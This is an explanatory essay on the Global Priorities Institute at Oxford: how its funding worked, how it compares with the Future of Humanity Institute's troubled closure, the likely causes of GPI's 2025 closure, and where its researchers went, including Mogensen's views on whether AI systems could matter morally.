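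GPI made longtermism its main focus in 2019, two years before Open Philanthropy gave the long-run future as a reason for funding it. Greaves and MacAskill were already circulating their paper on strong longtermism by then. These dates don't fit very well with the idea that GPI chose its focus to suit its donor. Open Philanthropy seems instead to have changed how it described the funding to reflect research GPI was already doing.

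The terms of the grants were also loose. The first four awards were for general support, and Open Philanthropy described the last two as money for operational costs. The grant descriptions include no requirement for particular findings. For the 2020 award, Open Philanthropy set the amount by combining the judgments of its Committee for Effective Altruism Support. People sympathetic to the movement were deciding how much GPI got, but they largely let GPI decide how to spend it.

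GPI staff published conclusions that were awkward for donors who care most about preventing extinction. The clearest example is Thorstad's critique of the case for reducing existential risk. Mogensen, whose post Ding's gift helped secure, found that some cautious donors have reason to prefer global health. This work probably would not have appeared if donors had been controlling GPI's conclusions.

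Dissent of this kind is weaker evidence about who chose the questions, because although Thorstad disagreed with many longtermists, he was still writing about longtermism. Donors also have little need to give instructions if they can pick an institute whose founders already share their interests, and GPI then hired people with those interests. In its advert for senior economists, *Senior Research Fellow in Economics*, GPI promised that researchers would set the agenda collectively. It also said it was "particularly keen" to hire people interested in longtermism, though others were welcome.

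Longlisted candidates for that job had to spend 20 minutes answering questions on video about the nature of their interest in effective altruism and global priorities research. GPI passed the recordings to the selection committee. An institute can reasonably ask whether applicants care about its subject, and candidates could be interested in effective altruism without agreeing with it. But the questions might well have put off a good economist who found effective altruism unconvincing or dull, and GPI was already struggling to recruit economists.

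The donors' influence probably worked mostly through this kind of selection. But GPI also needed regular new awards from Open Philanthropy, which from 2022 supported it as part of the funder's work on catastrophic risks. Any director would have known that abandoning the subject could put that funding at risk, even if nobody at Open Philanthropy ever mentioned it. GPI kept working on catastrophic risks until the end, so it never found out how dropping them would have affected its funding.

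## Why did the institute close in 2025, and was it the same story as the Future of Humanity Institute?

Neither GPI nor Oxford has publicly explained why GPI closed. There is little evidence that it closed for the same reason as the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which had closed fifteen months earlier after years of conflict with the faculty both institutes belonged to. GPI went on hiring while FHI could not, and nobody has described a comparable quarrel between GPI and the faculty. Scarce money and the lack of a permanent director seem likelier causes, but that is an inference.

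### Two institutes in one building

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study big-picture questions about humanity, such as what might wipe it out. GPI held most of its seminars in early 2018 on FHI's premises. They took place in the Petrov Room at Littlegate House, where visitors had to buzz for FHI at the entrance, according to the University of Oxford's events listing. Caviola and O'Keeffe-O'Donovan both spoke there that May and later worked for GPI. Vivalt, then at the Australian National University, helped to organise a GPI seminar at Nuffield College in March, five years before she became director.

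In its advert for senior economists, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) told applicants that it shared an office with FHI and worked closely with it. The same advert listed GPI's location as the economics department's building, so the two may already have been partly separate. After the pandemic they were neighbours again, with offices in Trajan House.

Their subjects overlapped so much that both institutes list *Moral Uncertainty*, by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, among their books. It is about how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right. GPI's researchers also took up FHI's ideas. In 2010 Bostrom and two co-authors argued that the historical record may make some catastrophes seem rarer than they are, because nobody can look back on a catastrophe that wiped out their own ancestors. They called this effect the "anthropic shadow". Teruji Thomas responded with a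 GPI working paper, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Patrick Butlin, lead author of a 2023 report on AI consciousness that FHI lists among its key papers, was on GPI's staff by the time GPI closed.

The two institutes were run very differently, though. FHI employed computer scientists, biologists and futurists as well as philosophers, and Bostrom tried to shield them all from ordinary academic life. They did not have to teach, and they felt less and less pressure to publish in journals.

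### How FHI ended

The fullest account of FHI's decline is by the journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told him that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The two sides also irritated each other over small things. FHI's staff once counted 308 emails to get a small grant paid into their account. The faculty criticised them for using Gmail and for travelling without risk assessments, and had to pay the monthly charges on a SIM card that FHI had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel.

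In 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), according to the institute's closing statement. Every former employee whom Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and similar measures were meant to throttle the institute. FHI could sometimes negotiate an exception, but by June 2022 its headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. FHI also lost a chance to expand a project led by Jan Kulveit that forecast the first wave of COVID-19. A donor offered to fund a worldwide version, but accepting the grant through the university proved too difficult.

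FHI's attempts to fix the relationship went badly. It asked Open Philanthropy, the biggest donor to both FHI and GPI, to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and Oxford did not take this well. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up FHI's programme for research scholars, resigned with a letter criticising Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year.

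In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email in which he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. Meanwhile, FHI's senior staff had been looking for alternatives, including a move to the physics faculty or out of Oxford. Late in 2023 the philosophy faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

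Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage FHI, and denied that the email had played any part. In public, the university said only that it regularly considers how best to organise its research and had decided, after doing so, to close FHI. Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, described a "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy" in a final report that The Oxford Times quoted. Bostrom complained of a "pressure to conform", according to Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper.

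Nearly all of this comes from FHI's side, since the faculty's chair declined to be interviewed. But former staff also blamed their own institute, which makes their account more believable than if they had blamed only Oxford. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

### GPI during the freeze

GPI answered to the same faculty as FHI but fared much better in these years. Bales joined in October 2021, about a year into FHI's freeze, and Caviola and Saad arrived after mid-2022. Open Philanthropy also awarded GPI money through the university in June 2021, while the faculty was preventing FHI from fundraising. The faculty would hardly have let GPI hire and raise money if it had wanted to be rid of every donor-funded institute that worked on the far future.

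The most likely reason for the difference is that GPI published papers in leading journals, which the faculty valued. Ough remarks in a footnote that GPI had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, and calls it less zany and more "academically legible" than FHI.

None of this shows what the faculty thought in 2025. By then both Greaves and her successor had stepped down. The faculty also knew it could close an institute, because it had already closed one. Effective altruism's reputation had suffered too in late 2022, when the crypto company of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed in a huge fraud.

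### The last months

On 1 December 2024, Vivalt announced her resignation and Bales's appointment as acting director. GPI showed little outward sign of closing in the first half of 2025. It published working papers until June, and in May it advertised that year's memorial lectures in *EA Organization Updates* (2025), a monthly round-up of news from the movement. The Parfit lecture took place on 16 June and the Atkinson lecture on 18 June. GPI closed at the end of July.

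This doesn't mean the closure was sudden. Organisers usually book lecturers months ahead, and an institute that knew it was closing would have good reason to publish its papers first.

The Global Priorities Institute replaced its website with a farewell page that consists mostly of its research agendas and a long list of publications. The page gives the closing date but no reason, and doesn't specify whether GPI, the faculty or the wider university made the decision. According to the page, "a community of interested researchers" will carry on many threads of the work. Readers can also sign up for news of any future research that continues GPI's mission.

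FHI blamed the faculty outright in its farewell. GPI's silence is only weak evidence against a bitter dispute, because some of its researchers stayed on at Oxford and people rarely quarrel publicly with their employer. The faculty, Open Philanthropy and GPI's senior philosophers do not appear to have published an explanation either.

### What could have closed it

A shortage of money is the obvious possible explanation. Vivalt had admitted that funding was tighter, and Open Philanthropy's last listed awards to GPI, in October 2023, were for operational costs, which recur every year. Oxford's hiring rules would have made a shortage affect GPI early. An institute in that position can look healthy while its existing fellows finish their terms, even if it can't replace them.

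Open Philanthropy's four-year grant of June 2021 was due to run out at about the time GPI closed, but the timing is not evidence that the grant's end caused the closure. The lack of later grants is also ambiguous, since Open Philanthropy may have turned GPI down, or GPI may equally have stopped applying because it had already decided to close. GPI also had other funders, and its fund at Effective Ventures still held some money a month before the institute closed.

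GPI also had trouble keeping a director. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan was acting director between Greaves and Vivalt. Vivalt then ran GPI on leave from the University of Toronto, and planned to return there in the autumn of 2023 to meet her teaching obligations. An economist or philosopher senior enough for the job usually has a permanent post elsewhere, and would have had to leave it, at least temporarily, for an institute funded by donations. GPI had already survived one period under an acting director, so a second would not necessarily have forced it to close, but it never announced a successor to Vivalt.

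These two problems would have made each other worse. Donors are reluctant to give an institute a large gift when they don't know who will run it, and few good candidates want to run one without secure funding. Some combination of the two is probably the best guess, because it fits the known facts without assuming an unreported quarrel.

The case against the faculty rests mainly on FHI. Oxford reportedly told Bostrom that it lacked the capacity to manage his institute, a reason that could apply to almost any small institute with many visitors and outside grants. Ough also quotes a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who thought the university had "a weird beef" with the movement, motivated by personal grudges. That is one anonymous person's impression, and GPI's hiring record counts against it.

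Oxford had no general policy of closing ethics institutes that depend on donors. The University of Oxford's *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute* announced that Thomas Douglas would take over that institute from 1 October 2026. The Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education funded the institute, which the philosopher Roger Crisp had spent the previous three years developing from an older centre. So Oxford was building up one donor-funded ethics institute while it lost two others. The comparison is imperfect because the Uehiro institute has a long-standing patron and no comparable tie to effective altruism, so a faculty could welcome it and still be tired of GPI.

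Another possible explanation, though a weak one, is that GPI had done its job. Vivalt believed that most global priorities research now happened at other universities, and someone who agreed might ask why the Oxford office was still needed. But a network of outside academics still needs somebody to run workshops and keep people in touch, and Vivalt saw that as GPI's role. Her strategy might still have made the decision to close easier to accept.

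### Where the people and the research went

Research on GPI's subject continued at Oxford after the institute closed. Rutgers' *Hilary Greaves*, a profile of GPI's founding director, describes her as a professor of philosophy at Oxford and a former director of GPI whose main research is still on global prioritisation. It is less clear what Bales did next, because Reuben College's undated profile *Adam Bales* lists his GPI post as current. It also lists a research fellowship at the college and says he works on the ethical and social questions that AI raises. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan had moved to the funder, Open Philanthropy, and led its research on how to choose between causes.

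Mogensen was still a senior researcher at Oxford in December 2025, when 80,000 Hours interviewed him about whether AI systems could matter morally without being conscious. He starts from the idea that anything that can be harmed or benefited deserves some moral concern. On one influential theory, you benefit when you get what you want. So if a system can want things without having any experiences, it might deserve moral concern.

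Much then depends on what wanting is. If it is just being motivated to act, a great many things have wants, possibly including companies. Mogensen pointed out that this view also makes it contradictory to say, as people ordinarily do, that you went to a boring meeting you didn't want to attend, since going shows you were motivated to go. He therefore preferred a stricter view, on which the wants that matter for welfare involve some positive emotion.

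That moves the question to whether there can be unconscious emotions. Mogensen gave the example of a driver whose steering fails at 60 miles an hour. The driver may be so intent on stopping the car that they only discover afterwards how terrified they were. Mogensen did not think such cases prove anything, and he did not fully accept the simple version of the argument. But he thought the possibility should be taken seriously because software is so easy to copy, so if we are wrong about one such system, we may be wrong about a vast number of them.

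Mogensen had been working on this before GPI closed. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen 2025), GPI's second working paper that year, argued that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing can be good or bad for it. A philosophy journal had accepted the paper by the time GPI put up its farewell page.

*Essays on Longtermism* had readers outside the university. The EA Forum ran an essay competition about the book in autumn 2025, with a first prize of $1,000 and a deadline of 20 October, according to the September edition of *EA Organization Updates*.

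FHI's people had scattered more widely. Ord stayed in Oxford, at the Oxford Martin School, but Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Bostrom left to found his own research organisation, where he is director of research, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.
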